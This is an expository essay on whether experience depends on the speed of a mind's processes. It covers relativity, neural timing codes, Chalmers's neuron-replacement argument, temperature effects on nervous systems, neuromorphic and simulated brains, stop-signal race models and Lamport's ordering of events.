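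Noise can also change which grain has the highest φₛ. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) applies a revised version of the measure to a pair of units that implement an unreliable AND rule, and shows that the amount of unreliability determines whether φₛ is higher for the pair described as one unit or as two. If a unit reliably switches at every update, a version that switches only at every thousandth update needs extra parts to count the updates in between, and those parts belong to the causal structure that IIT measures. So the grain stretches in exact proportion to the slowdown if the micro updates slow with everything else. Otherwise it may stretch, stay the same or move to another level, depending on how the engineer slowed the system.

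### The argument from relativity

An argument from relativity seems to rule out any dependence of experience on rate. The brain of the traveler near the speed of light runs a thousand times more slowly in Earth's frame of reference than in the traveler's own, and neither description is more correct than the other. According to this argument, the traveler's experience cannot depend on the rate because it cannot vary with who is measuring.

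This does show that experience cannot depend on the rate in whatever frame an observer happens to choose. But every frame agrees on *proper time*, the time that a clock traveling with the brain would record. Over a short stretch of the brain's path,

dT² = dt² − dx²/c²

where dt and dx are the time and distance in any one frame, c is the speed of light, and dT is the proper time. Observers disagree about dt and dx but get the same dT.

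Suppose observers on Earth measure one cycle of the traveler's brain rhythm every 25 seconds. After correcting for the traveler's motion, they calculate forty cycles per second of proper time, the same rate the traveler measures. Now suppose a brain on a desk completes one cycle every 25 seconds by the desk clock. Observers in all frames agree that this cycle takes 25 seconds of proper time. A theory on which rate matters can therefore treat the two brains differently without contradicting relativity. Proper time does vary within a brain, because gravity makes clocks run faster at the top of the head than at the bottom, but the difference is only about two parts in 10¹⁷.

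A second is defined as a fixed number of oscillations of the radiation from a cesium atom, so calling a brain slow means comparing it with cesium or some other process. If every process in the universe slowed by the same factor, including cesium oscillations, light and gravitational collapse, no measurement would differ. Theories on which the absolute rate matters are therefore also about a kind of relative timing, between a mind's processes and a physical process that need not be part of its functional organization.

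### Rejecting the principle or adding a condition

Suppose engineers build a silicon system with exactly a person's functional organization and run it at the person's speed. Anyone who denies that the system has the same experiences as the person rejects organizational invariance for some reason other than a difference in speed.

McFadden would deny that the system was conscious if it were a conventional computer, since he predicts that such computers will never be conscious. Penrose and Hameroff would deny it for any system without the right quantum collapses. Under IIT, whether the system is conscious depends on its hardware. Campero and colleagues explain that φₛ stays low for a brain simulated on a serial processor, at every level of description, because everything the simulated neurons do passes through the same few physical components. Chalmers would count the simulation as an isomorph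 if it preserved the dependencies among the neurons. IIT still implies a stricter kind of invariance, because it treats a physical system as nothing more than its complete table of micro-level probabilities. Two systems with the same table have the same experience, however long their updates take.

On a more modest view, the silicon system is conscious at normal speed but must run within a certain range of speeds to be conscious. The minimum density of computation in *Causal Event Networks* is a condition of this kind if measured in operations per second. Campero and colleagues also cite J. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein, who argue that correct timing is part of the task in real-time computing. If computation is defined to include timing, a version of Chalmers's principle could still hold for systems that share both an organization and a pace.

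Defenders of this view have to explain where its range of speeds comes from. They cannot simply take a timescale from microtubules or brain fields, since they hold that a silicon system without them is conscious. Unless some other process sets the range, Chalmers's charge of arbitrariness applies. They must also explain what happens to experience as a mind gradually slows past the limit. Penrose and Hameroff can answer the charge because they tie experience to a specific physical process, but for the same reason they have to reject organizational invariance at every speed.

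## Neural codes that depend on relative timing

Most neurons signal to one another with *spikes*, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and look much alike. The information must therefore lie in the number of spikes or in their timing. In a *rate code*, only the number of spikes in some period matters, while in a *temporal code* their timing matters too. For example, five spikes spread evenly over 100 milliseconds and five packed into the first 20 are the same signal under a rate code that counts over 100 milliseconds, but different signals under a temporal code. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* describes which code neurons use as a contentious and open question, and suggests that different neurons use different ones. The boundary between the codes also depends on the counting period, since a rate counted over 2 milliseconds is hardly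 different from a spike time.

One might expect a partial slowdown to threaten only temporal codes, but counting takes time as well. Suppose a receiving cell adds one unit of voltage for each incoming spike, and the voltage leaks away with a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. If spikes arrive every d milliseconds, the voltage just after each spike settles at

1/(1 − e^(−d/τ))

With a spike every 5 milliseconds, this is about 4.5 units. If the spikes come ten times more slowly and the leak stays the same, it is about 1.1. A cell with a threshold of 3 units fires in the first case but not in the second. If the leak slows by the same factor as the spikes, d/τ is unchanged and the cell still fires. A rate code tolerates irregularity, because moving single spikes by a millisecond or two hardly changes the total, but some temporal codes tolerate much less.

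### Locating a sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear before the left. Carr and MacLeod (2010), in *Microseconds Matter*, put the useful range of this delay at about 600 microseconds for humans and 150 for gerbils, whose heads are smaller. Humans and barn owls can distinguish sounds about 2 degrees apart. All animals that locate sounds this way detect time differences of tens of microseconds, although a single spike can last a millisecond or more.

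In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could do this:

1. Each ear sends spikes, in step with the sound wave, along an axon (a neuron's output fiber) that passes a row of neurons.
2. The axons from the two ears run along the row in opposite directions, so a neuron near one end receives the left ear's spikes early and the right ear's late.
3. Each neuron fires most when spikes from both ears arrive together.
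4. If a sound reaches the right ear 300 microseconds early, the spikes coincide at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 300 microseconds longer. The position of the most active neuron gives the direction.

Neuroscientists later found such a circuit in the barn owl, but mammals seem to work differently. In gerbils and guinea pigs, according to *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model*, the neurons respond to a broad range of delays, and most respond best to delays at the edge of what the animal's head can produce, or beyond it. *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* reports that the best delays in each hemisphere center on one eighth of the sound's cycle, or 250 microseconds for a 500-hertz tone. The brain could then work out the sound's direction by comparing the activity of two large populations of neurons,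 one in each hemisphere.

The two accounts make different predictions about quiet sounds. If perceived direction depends on which neuron is most active, loudness should not affect it. If it depends on how strongly each population fires, quiet sounds should seem closer to the middle. *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* reports experiments in which quiet sounds did seem closer to the middle. Mammals still need neurons that detect coincidences, which are found in the medial superior olive, part of the brainstem. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* explains that researchers still disagree about how these neurons achieve their precision and where their internal delays come from.

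If everything, including the sound, slows down a thousandfold, a delay of 300 microseconds between the ears becomes 0.3 seconds. The internal delays grow by the same factor, so the same neurons fire. Suppose instead that spikes normally take 4 milliseconds to arrive from each ear, and only the left ear's spikes begin to take 5 percent longer. They then arrive 200 microseconds late, as they would for a sound on the right. If the delay grows with the sine of the angle, a sound from straight ahead seems to come from about 20 degrees to the right.

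### The first spikes from the retina

The eyes rest on one spot for only a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for counting spikes. In 2008 Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister reported that some ganglion cells, the retinal cells whose axons form the optic nerve, signal the structure of a new image in salamanders by how soon they first fire. *Computing Complex Visual Features with Retinal Spike Times* describes recordings in which a grating in one of eight positions replaced a gray field. The cells typically fired a burst of spikes whatever the grating's position, but the delay before the burst varied systematically with that position. Signals about darkening cross the retina faster than signals about brightening, so a cell fires sooner when a dark bar covers its patch of the image.

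The brain can learn little from one cell's delay unless it also has a signal for when the image appeared. Comparing the firing times of two cells avoids this problem. If one fires 60 milliseconds after the image appears and another fires after 80, the gap is 20 milliseconds regardless of when the image appeared. Gollisch and Meister found that these relative delays stay much the same when the contrast changes, and that they give a clearer reconstruction of an image than spike counts do.

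The code may take a different form in other species. Portelli, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid neural coding in the mouse retina*, recorded 469 ganglion cells from five mouse retinas and found no pair whose relative delay clearly depended on the image. They attribute this to the cells' high spontaneous activity. But the order of first spikes across the whole population did differ between images.

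A uniform slowdown preserves this order and the ratios between the delays. If only the signals about brightening slow down, the gap between a cell under a dark bar and a cell under a bright one grows, and the brain receives the pattern for a different image. Small errors must be tolerable, since *Axonal Transmission in the Retina Introduces a Small Dispersion of Relative Timing* finds that the axons already shift the cells' relative timing a little.

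### The order of two spikes

Timing also affects learning. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo grew neurons from the rat hippocampus in a dish and made connected pairs fire together sixty times, once a second. When the receiving cell fired within about 20 milliseconds after the sender's signal, the synapse between them became stronger. When it fired within about 20 milliseconds before the signal, the synapse became weaker. Neuroscientists call this *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. If Δt is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, a common model of the change in strength is

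Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

where A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes and τ is about 20 milliseconds.

A uniform slowdown leaves Δt/τ unchanged, so each pair of spikes has the same effect as before. If the spikes move ten times further apart while the synapse's chemistry runs at its usual speed, a gap of 5 milliseconds becomes 50, and the strengthening drops from 78 percent of its maximum to 8 percent. Delaying only the sender's signal by 10 milliseconds changes Δt from +5 to −5, so the synapse weakens instead of strengthening. The delay may not affect what the receiver does at the time, but over many repetitions it changes how the receiver depends on the sender, which in Chalmers's terms is a change in the organization itself.

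Learning from rewards also depends on a longer interval, between a pair of spikes and the dopamine that follows. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* discusses a model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. In this model, a pair of spikes leaves a chemical trace, c, that fades, and the synapse changes at a rate of c × d, where d is the concentration of dopamine. If the trace fades with a time constant of one second and the dopamine arrives one second after the spikes, 37 percent of the trace remains. If the dopamine takes ten times as long to arrive but the trace fades at the same rate, less than a hundredth of one percent remains, and the synapse hardly changes.

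Neurons in a dish may not be typical, however. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that they have combinations of receptors that neuroscientists do not see in living brains. In 2020 Yanis Inglebert and colleagues tested slices of hippocampus at natural calcium levels and found that pairs of single spikes did not produce the classic pattern. The strengthening returned when the cells fired faster or in bursts, so the effect of spike order depends partly on rate.

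### Delays that select a pattern

Signals take different times to travel along different axons, and Izhikevich argued in 2006 that networks can use these differences. Suppose neurons A, B and C each connect to both X and Y. Their signals take 2, 6 and 10 milliseconds to reach X, and 9, 5 and 1 milliseconds to reach Y. X and Y each fire only if all three signals arrive within 2 milliseconds of one another.

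| Firing times of A, B, C | Arrivals at X | Arrivals at Y | Which fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 0 ms | 10, 10, 10 ms | 17, 9, 1 ms | X |
| 0, 4, 8 ms | 2, 10, 18 ms | 9, 9, 9 ms | Y |
| 0, 0, 0 ms | 2, 6, 10 ms | 9, 5, 1 ms | Neither |

A, B and C each fire once in every row, so their spike counts cannot explain the difference. Izhikevich simulated a thousand neurons with delays of up to 20 milliseconds and let spike-timing-dependent plasticity adjust the synapses. Groups of neurons came to fire in precise, repeatable sequences. There were more of these groups than neurons, because one neuron can belong to many groups. It is unknown whether brains use such groups.

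If the intervals between spikes, the delays and the 2-millisecond window all stretch by the same factor, X still responds to the first pattern and Y to the second. If only the axons change, and conduct at half their original speed, the spikes of the first pattern reach X at 12, 16 and 20 milliseconds, and X does not respond. X would now respond to the first pattern if the intervals between its spikes were doubled.

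### How far the cortex relies on precise timing

The evidence for these four mechanisms comes from the brainstem, the retina, neurons in a dish and a simulation, so it does not show how much the working cortex relies on precise timing. The brain can also convert a temporal code into a rate code, as the medial superior olive does when it turns microsecond delays into firing rates.

Michael London and colleagues made a strong case for rate codes in 2010. They found that one extra spike in a single neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Since stray spikes are common, this amplification must constantly produce noise unrelated to the stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, unless many inputs arrive together and produce a large, fast jump in voltage. They rarely saw such jumps.

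The cortex can nevertheless use fine timing when an experimenter supplies it. In 2008 Yang Yang and colleagues stimulated two sites in the auditory cortex of rats and rewarded the rats for responding to the difference in timing between the two. The rats could use differences as short as 3 milliseconds.

More recent evidence comes from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Weizhen Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the order in which neurons in the anterior temporal lobe fired, within brief bursts of activity, carried information about the kind of image a person was viewing. Stefanie Liebe and colleagues (2025) tested a popular theory that the brain remembers a sequence by firing neurons in the order of its items, at successive points of a slow brain rhythm. The point in the rhythm at which neurons fired did depend on an item's place in the sequence,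 but they did not fire in the order of the items. Timing therefore carries some information in these regions, which is consistent with the view that firing rates carry most of the information in most of the cortex.

### A chip that is five milliseconds late

Suppose a chip in Chalmers's replacement series computes the right spikes but sends each one 5 milliseconds late. In the medial superior olive, that delay is about eight times the whole range of interaural delays. If the chip replaces neuron A in the example above, its signal reaches X at 15 milliseconds while the others arrive at 10, and X does not fire. If the chip sends signals to a cell that other inputs cause to fire 3 milliseconds after the original neuron's signal would have arrived, the cell fires 2 milliseconds before the chip's signal arrives, and the synapse weakens instead of strengthening. The chip does not duplicate the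 neuron's role in any of these cases, though it might where other cells respond only to the number of its spikes over a long period.

Replacing every neuron with an equally late chip would not solve the problem, because each chip adds a fixed delay, whereas a uniform slowdown would multiply every duration by the same factor. A signal that passes through two chips arrives 10 milliseconds late and one that passes through six arrives 30 milliseconds late, so signals that used to arrive together no longer do.

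Late chips could also disrupt the brain's rhythms. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes an experiment in which flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, but the experimenters made the smaller one attractive by activating a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The brain's rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second then synchronized with the smaller object's flicker. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that such large-scale rhythms, combined with signals between individual cells, are central to experience. A 5-millisecond delay is between a tenth and a seventh of one cycle of the fly's rhythm. If delays vary randomly among the chips with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, a 25-hertz rhythm summed across them loses about a quarter of its strength.

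### Cao's case for physical detail

A faster chip would fix the delay, but Cao thinks replacement neurons face a much harder problem. A part's function limits what it can be made of. If neurons only had to fire or stay silent, many materials would work. Real neurons also respond to substances such as nitric oxide, which diffuses between cells, and to neighboring cells called astrocytes. A neuron's activity changes the neuron itself, and Cao counts these internal changes among the neuron's outputs because they affect its later responses. The neuron may not even be the right unit to replace, since a single dendrite (one of its input branches) can produce local spikes that rarely affect the rest of the cell.

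Cao also counts speed as part of the function, because behavior is partly defined by its timing and many mental states depend on quick responses. This makes the other demands harder to meet. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a chip that simulated every relevant molecule might always respond too late. She concludes that far fewer physical systems could share a brain's functions than philosophers usually suppose.

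Cao notes that her argument is consistent with organizational invariance, because she doubts only that very different materials can have the same organization. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses this point to distinguish her from Ned Block, who thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its function. Campero and colleagues think computational functionalism could accommodate Cao's demands about timing, but they would count a requirement for particular chemistry as a more serious departure from functionalism.

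### Jitter as a limit on precision

When a neuron receives the same input twice, the timing of its spikes typically varies by a millisecond or less, partly because the channels in its membrane open and close at random. In a passage of *The Conscious Mind* that he raised with Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers answers demands for very fine detail by arguing that a neuron's replacement only has to produce a result within the range that this noise allows, since the neuron itself could have produced that result.

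This is convincing for a single spike, but a replacement also has to match the average. Suppose a neuron's spike times have a standard deviation of σ, and a chip with the same jitter is late by b on average. After n independent spikes, the standard error of the average is σ/√n, so the delay amounts to

b√n/σ

standard errors. If σ is 1 millisecond and b is half a millisecond, no single spike gives the chip away, but after a hundred spikes its lateness is five standard errors. Cells that combine many inputs could be sensitive to this, and so could a synapse that changes a little with each pair of spikes. The chip should therefore match the neuron's whole distribution of spike times, including any tendency to be early or late together with its neighbors. It does not need to reproduce the particular times at which the neuron would have fired.

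Godfrey-Smith is not satisfied with the noise reply. He regards the noise itself as a functional feature of living cells. He also points out that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so small differences accumulate in ways that comparing a neuron and a chip on one operation would miss. He thinks there are no perfect functional duplicates, only degrees of similarity, and that even an extra millisecond makes a tiny difference to experience. In a gradual replacement, these differences could add up, a little at first and then a lot.

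His objection works against a chip that responds correctly today but does not change with use as the neuron would have, and is weaker against one that also matches how the neuron changes. The brain with chips would still gradually diverge from the original, but noise would also make the original brain diverge from itself if it lived through the same day twice. If the two kinds of divergence have the same statistics, a difference between the brains after a year is not evidence that the chips have changed the organization. Engineers might never build such a chip, for the reasons Cao gives, but it would not need to be more precise than a neuron.

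## Nervous systems and brain simulations run at other speeds

The speed of a nervous system changes in ordinary life, because most of its chemistry runs faster when it is warmer. In summer, a crab in shallow water can go from 8 to 24 °C within a day. Biologists describe the effect on a process with its *temperature coefficient*, the factor by which its rate rises when the temperature rises by 10 °C:

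Q₁₀ = rate at (T + 10 °C) / rate at T

When the temperature changes by ΔT degrees, the rate of a process changes by a factor of Q₁₀^(ΔT/10). If every process in a brain had the same Q₁₀, cooling the brain would slow them all by the same factor. But chemical reactions differ in how strongly they respond to temperature, as *Firing Hot, Firing Cold* (Robinson, 2010) points out. Many biological processes have a Q₁₀ of about 2. *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (Tang, Goeritz and colleagues, 2010) gives a range from 1.5 to almost 100 for ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents.

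Suppose two signals each take 10 milliseconds to reach a neuron, one by a process with a Q₁₀ of 2 and the other by a process with a Q₁₀ of 3. After 10 °C of cooling, the first takes 20 milliseconds and the second takes 30, so signals that used to arrive together now arrive 10 milliseconds apart. The ratio of the second delay to the first has risen from 1 to 1.5, and a change of one degree alters it by about 4 percent. Warming can also reverse the order in which the signals arrive. If the first signal initially takes 10 milliseconds and the second takes 12, then after 10 °C of warming the first takes 5 milliseconds and the second takes 4.

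### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

Tang and colleagues tested a neural circuit that keeps working when warmed, which one would not expect from these numbers. They removed the stomatogastric nervous system, which controls how a crab chews and filters its food, from *Cancer borealis* crabs and kept it alive in a dish of saline. Three groups of its neurons, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in turn. The *phase* of a burst is its delay from the start of the PD burst divided by the length of the whole cycle.

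In seven preparations warmed from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, a Q₁₀ of 2.32, while the phases hardly changed. An event 40 percent of the way through the cycle would come 0.57 seconds after the start at 7 °C and 0.14 seconds after it at 23 °C. None of the phases had a Q₁₀ significantly different from 1. The end of the LP burst deviated most, with a Q₁₀ of 0.94, which would reduce its phase by about 9 percent over 16 degrees. Seven preparations are too few to rule out a shift of that size.

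The parts of the circuit did not all speed up equally. One potassium current, I_A, shuts off at a rate with a Q₁₀ of 3.78, so it shut off more than eight times as fast at 23 °C as at 7 °C, while the rhythm went only about four times as fast. The phases seem to hold steady because warmth speeds up both I_A, which delays the LP neuron's burst, and another current, I_h, which advances it.

The warm ganglion is very nearly a uniformly sped-up version of the cold one when described in terms of bursts, but a finer description shows a difference. When Tang and colleagues stretched the voltage traces to the same cycle length, the traces almost coincided. However, the inhibitory currents into the LP neuron were nearly five times larger in the warm ganglion, so warming had changed the circuit's states as well as its rates.

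Chalmers's definition also covers what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, and the cold and warm ganglia, despite their matching rhythms, respond differently to the same disturbance. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, blocked I_h with cesium. The LP burst then began and ended too early in the cycle at 11 °C, and earlier still as they warmed the ganglion to 21 °C. This would count as a difference in organization if the description of the system included the currents, but not if it mentioned only the bursts.

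The stability is also hard to achieve. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,270 bursting neurons and gave all the gates in their ion channels a Q₁₀ of 2. Only 60.5 percent of the neurons kept bursting over the whole temperature range and burst steadily faster as it got warmer. Giving every gate the same Q₁₀ was not enough, presumably because a membrane also takes time to charge, and the simulation did not speed up the charging along with the gates. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a model of the whole circuit with 31 conductances and 24 values of Q₁₀, and uses a search algorithm to find combinations that work, because finding one at random was virtually impossible.

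Evolution has presumably done a similar search over the temperatures that crabs encounter. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) write in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* that the three-part rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", beyond those temperatures.

### Stretching a bird's song

Zebra finches keep their bodies warm, so slowing part of a finch's brain requires cooling that part directly. In 2008 Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, a region that drives the bird's song. The song slowed at all time scales but kept its acoustic structure, according to *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs*. Cooling RA, the next region along the pathway to the vocal organ, did not affect the song's timing.

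Song tempo changes by about 3 percent per degree, a Q₁₀ of only about 1.3. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* reports the same slope without any cooling device. A finch's brain is warmer when the bird sings to another bird than when it sings to none, and its temperature also varies over the day. These changes explain nearly all the differences in tempo between the two kinds of singing and between times of day.

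Long and Fee's experiment slowed only part of the bird, since the rest stayed warm. The bird sang longer notes at their usual pitch, whereas playing a recording of the song at a lower speed would also have lowered the pitch. The song kept its internal proportions because one brain region controlled the timing and the downstream regions followed it. Output that slows proportionally is therefore poor evidence that every process producing it slowed by the same proportion.

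In canaries, this stretching has a limit. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes cooling HVC in seven males. Their syllables stretched with cooling of up to about 5 °C, but with further cooling many of the complex ones broke into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* argues that commands running only downward from HVC cannot account for the breaking. It proposes that HVC also receives signals back from lower regions, and that cooling makes HVC's bursts longer and slightly later. In this model, mild cooling stretches the pattern, while stronger cooling makes the circuit produce a different one.

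### Body temperature and human time judgment

People, unlike crabs and finches, can report what a change of speed is like, though only over a small range. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his feverish wife counted seconds too quickly, and he then timed her counting at different temperatures. In general, people judge intervals as shorter when they are warmer and longer when they are cooler, especially intervals of seconds to minutes. *Frequency matters*, a review, describes this as perhaps the simplest and most reliable result about stretched and compressed time estimates.

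A common explanation, also given in *Effect of Exercise-Related Factors on the Perception of Time*, is that the brain contains a pacemaker that pulses faster when it is warmer. Someone who has learned an interval as a certain number of pulses then reaches that number too soon. If the pacemaker had a Q₁₀ of 2, a fever of 1.5 °C would speed it up by 11 percent, and a person counting out a minute would finish after about 54 seconds.

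Van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, raised people's body temperature by immersing them in warm water. The participants underestimated an interval they had learned beforehand and made choices faster under a deadline. This is consistent with heat speeding up more than an isolated internal clock. The results do not establish that all mental processes sped up by the same factor, and the warm water may also have made people uncomfortable or impatient.

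These findings concern judgments of duration, so a skeptic who thinks that experience depends on absolute rate can accept them all.

The range is also too narrow to provide much evidence against the skeptic's view. With a Q₁₀ of 2, a temperature change of 2 °C alters the speed of a process by about 15 percent. Slowing the process a thousandfold would require about 100 °C of cooling, and a brain would stop working before it got that cold.

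### Circuits built to run fast

Engineers can change a circuit's speed much further, and can try to change the speed of all its parts together. BrainScaleS is a family of chips on which small analog circuits behave like neurons and synapses. A voltage on a capacitor rises and leaks away in continuous time, as the voltage across a neuron's membrane does, so nothing in these circuits has to calculate the neuron's next state.

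The time constant of such a circuit is its capacitance divided by its conductance, so small capacitors and large currents make it fast. The first large system, described in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), ran 10,000 times faster than biology. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs 1,000 times faster, and each chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) explains that the chip's designers shortened the time constants of both neurons and synapses. A membrane that would lose its charge over 20 milliseconds does so over 20 microseconds, and a synaptic current that would last 5 milliseconds lasts 5 microseconds, so the ratio between the two durations remains 4 to 1.

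Spikes travel between the chip's neurons as digital messages, and the digital circuits that carry them do not speed up automatically. If a message took one microsecond to arrive, the delay would be a full millisecond of the network's time, enough to disrupt some of the neural codes that rely on fine timing. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes simulations, repeated with random variations, that the chip's designers used to verify that the calibrated neuron circuits can always emulate their biological counterparts. These simulations compare the circuits with a mathematical model of a neuron, and matching a model is weaker evidence than matching a living cell.

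*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) notes that BrainScaleS circuits cannot be made slow enough to interact with the ordinary world in real time. In *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) therefore paired the chip with an accelerated environment. In their three examples, the agent and its environment both ran several orders of magnitude faster than the natural systems they were modeled on. A uniform speed-up requires the inputs to be accelerated too.

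### Simulations slower and faster than biology

A conventional computer calculates the state of each simulated neuron step by step, and the time this takes depends on the machine. The *real-time factor* is the ratio of physical time to biological time. A factor of 20 means the machine needs 20 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

| System | Neurons | Physical time per biological second |
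|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 per chip | 0.001 s |
| Cortical microcircuit on Graphcore processors | 77,169 | 0.044 s |
| The same microcircuit on SpiNNaker, first attempt | 77,169 | 20 s |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | about 9 million | up to 32 s |
| Large network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 2,482 s |

The microcircuit is the most informative case, because many groups have run the same model at very different speeds. It represents one square millimeter of cortex, with about 300 million synapses. SpiNNaker, a computer designed to simulate neurons, at first ran it 20 times slower than biology. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran it 22.7 times faster than biology, on processors made for machine learning. That is about 450 times as fast as the early SpiNNaker run.

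Schöfmann and colleagues checked their version against NEST, a widely used simulator that runs on ordinary processors. They compared the firing rates of each population of neurons, the correlations between neurons, and the intervals between spikes. A match in these statistics shows that the network's characteristic activity survives a large change of speed, but not that every neuron fired at the same simulated moment in both versions. The activity survives because the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every processor core waits for the slowest before the next step begins. A delay in one part of the machine therefore holds up the whole network without changing the simulated intervals.

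A simulation's speed can also vary as it runs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites a simulation of a cat's visual cortex that slowed in proportion to its neurons' average firing rate. At one spike per second, it would take about 643 seconds to simulate one second, and at five, nearly an hour. A simulated cat would therefore run more slowly when its brain was more active.

A complete simulation of a person, run at one thirty-second of normal speed, would show that function survives the slowdown. It would not convince a skeptic about slow minds, because the simulated person would say the same things whether or not the skeptic was right.

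No existing model comes close to such a simulation. In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the model has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions and was built from measurements of real cells and their wiring. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it needed at most 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He said the result showed that such a model is technically feasible, but warned that running it does not make it complete or accurate. The model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond)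 and detailed sensory input.

Larger simulations have similar gaps. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but only at rest and with synapses that never change. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans. They left out plasticity because too little is known about it across the whole brain. Speed is also an obstacle, because learning takes hours or days, and one simulated day would take 32 days of computing at Fugaku's rate or almost seven years at the K computer's.

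## Races between subprocesses

The simulated cortical microcircuit waits for its slowest part before each step, but a brain does not. When two neural processes run at once, what a person does can depend on which finishes first. This is called a *race*, and slowing one process can change the winner.

### Stopping an action

In a typical stop-signal task, a person presses a left or right button as soon as an arrow appears. On a minority of trials, a second signal follows the arrow, and the person is supposed to not press. In 1984 the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed that the arrow starts a *go process* and the stop signal starts a *stop process*. The person presses the button if the go process finishes first and does nothing if the stop process does. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) describe this as one of the best-known race models, which psychologists use to explain which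 response people make and how long it takes.

Let G be the time the go process takes, S the time the stop process takes, and D the delay between the arrow and the stop signal. The action escapes when

G < D + S

The model explains why people fail to stop more often when the signal comes later. According to *Stopping eyes and hands*, the go process is then more likely to win. When people fail to stop, they usually respond faster than on trials without a stop signal, because only the quicker go processes beat the stop process. The model also provides an estimate of S, which can't be observed directly because a successful stop produces no response. In an example from *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, people fail to stop half the time when the signal comes 100 milliseconds after the arrow. The stop process must then finish at the median go time, 300 milliseconds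 after the arrow, so S is 200 milliseconds.

Logan and Cowan assumed that the two processes are independent, but the evidence for this is weaker than for a race. *The role of the SLC6A3 3’ UTR VNTR in nicotine effects* treats its participants' faster responses on failed stops as confirmation of independence, but races between dependent processes can produce the same pattern. In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), including Logan, found that the assumption fails badly when the stop signal comes soon after the arrow. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* reports that going and stopping interfere with each other when people must first work out whether they should obey a signal. If the two processes share a limited capacity, slowing one may also slow the other, so a partial slowdown might spread beyond the part where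 it began.

### A worked example

Suppose the go process takes 400 milliseconds, the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow, and the stop process takes 220.

| Change | Go process finishes | Stop signal arrives | Stop process finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 ms | 200 ms | 420 ms | Action escapes |
| Only the go process slower, by a tenth | 440 ms | 200 ms | 420 ms | Action stopped |
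| Every interval doubled, signal delay included | 800 ms | 400 ms | 840 ms | Action escapes |
| Both processes doubled, signal delay unchanged | 800 ms | 200 ms | 640 ms | Action stopped |

Slowing only the go process by a tenth reverses the result. Slowing both processes by a tenth does not, because the go process then finishes at 440 milliseconds and the stop process at 442. If both slow by a factor of k while the signal still arrives at 200 milliseconds, the action still occurs when 400k < 200 + 220k, or k < 10/9. Slowing both processes by more than about 11 percent therefore changes what the person does, because the signal's arrival time stays fixed.

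### When speed makes no difference

The parts of a computer network rarely run at predictable rates, so computer scientists have studied closely which systems give the same results at any speed. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined the order of events without using a clock. In a system whose processes send one another messages, event a *happened before* event b if

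1. both belong to the same process and a comes first;
2. a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message; or
3. a happened before some event that happened before b.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, so neither can have affected the other. Suppose Ana posts a letter at noon, and Ben, in another city, eats an apple at one o'clock and opens the letter the next day. Posting the letter happened before opening it but is concurrent with eating the apple, even though Ana posted the letter an hour earlier by the clock.

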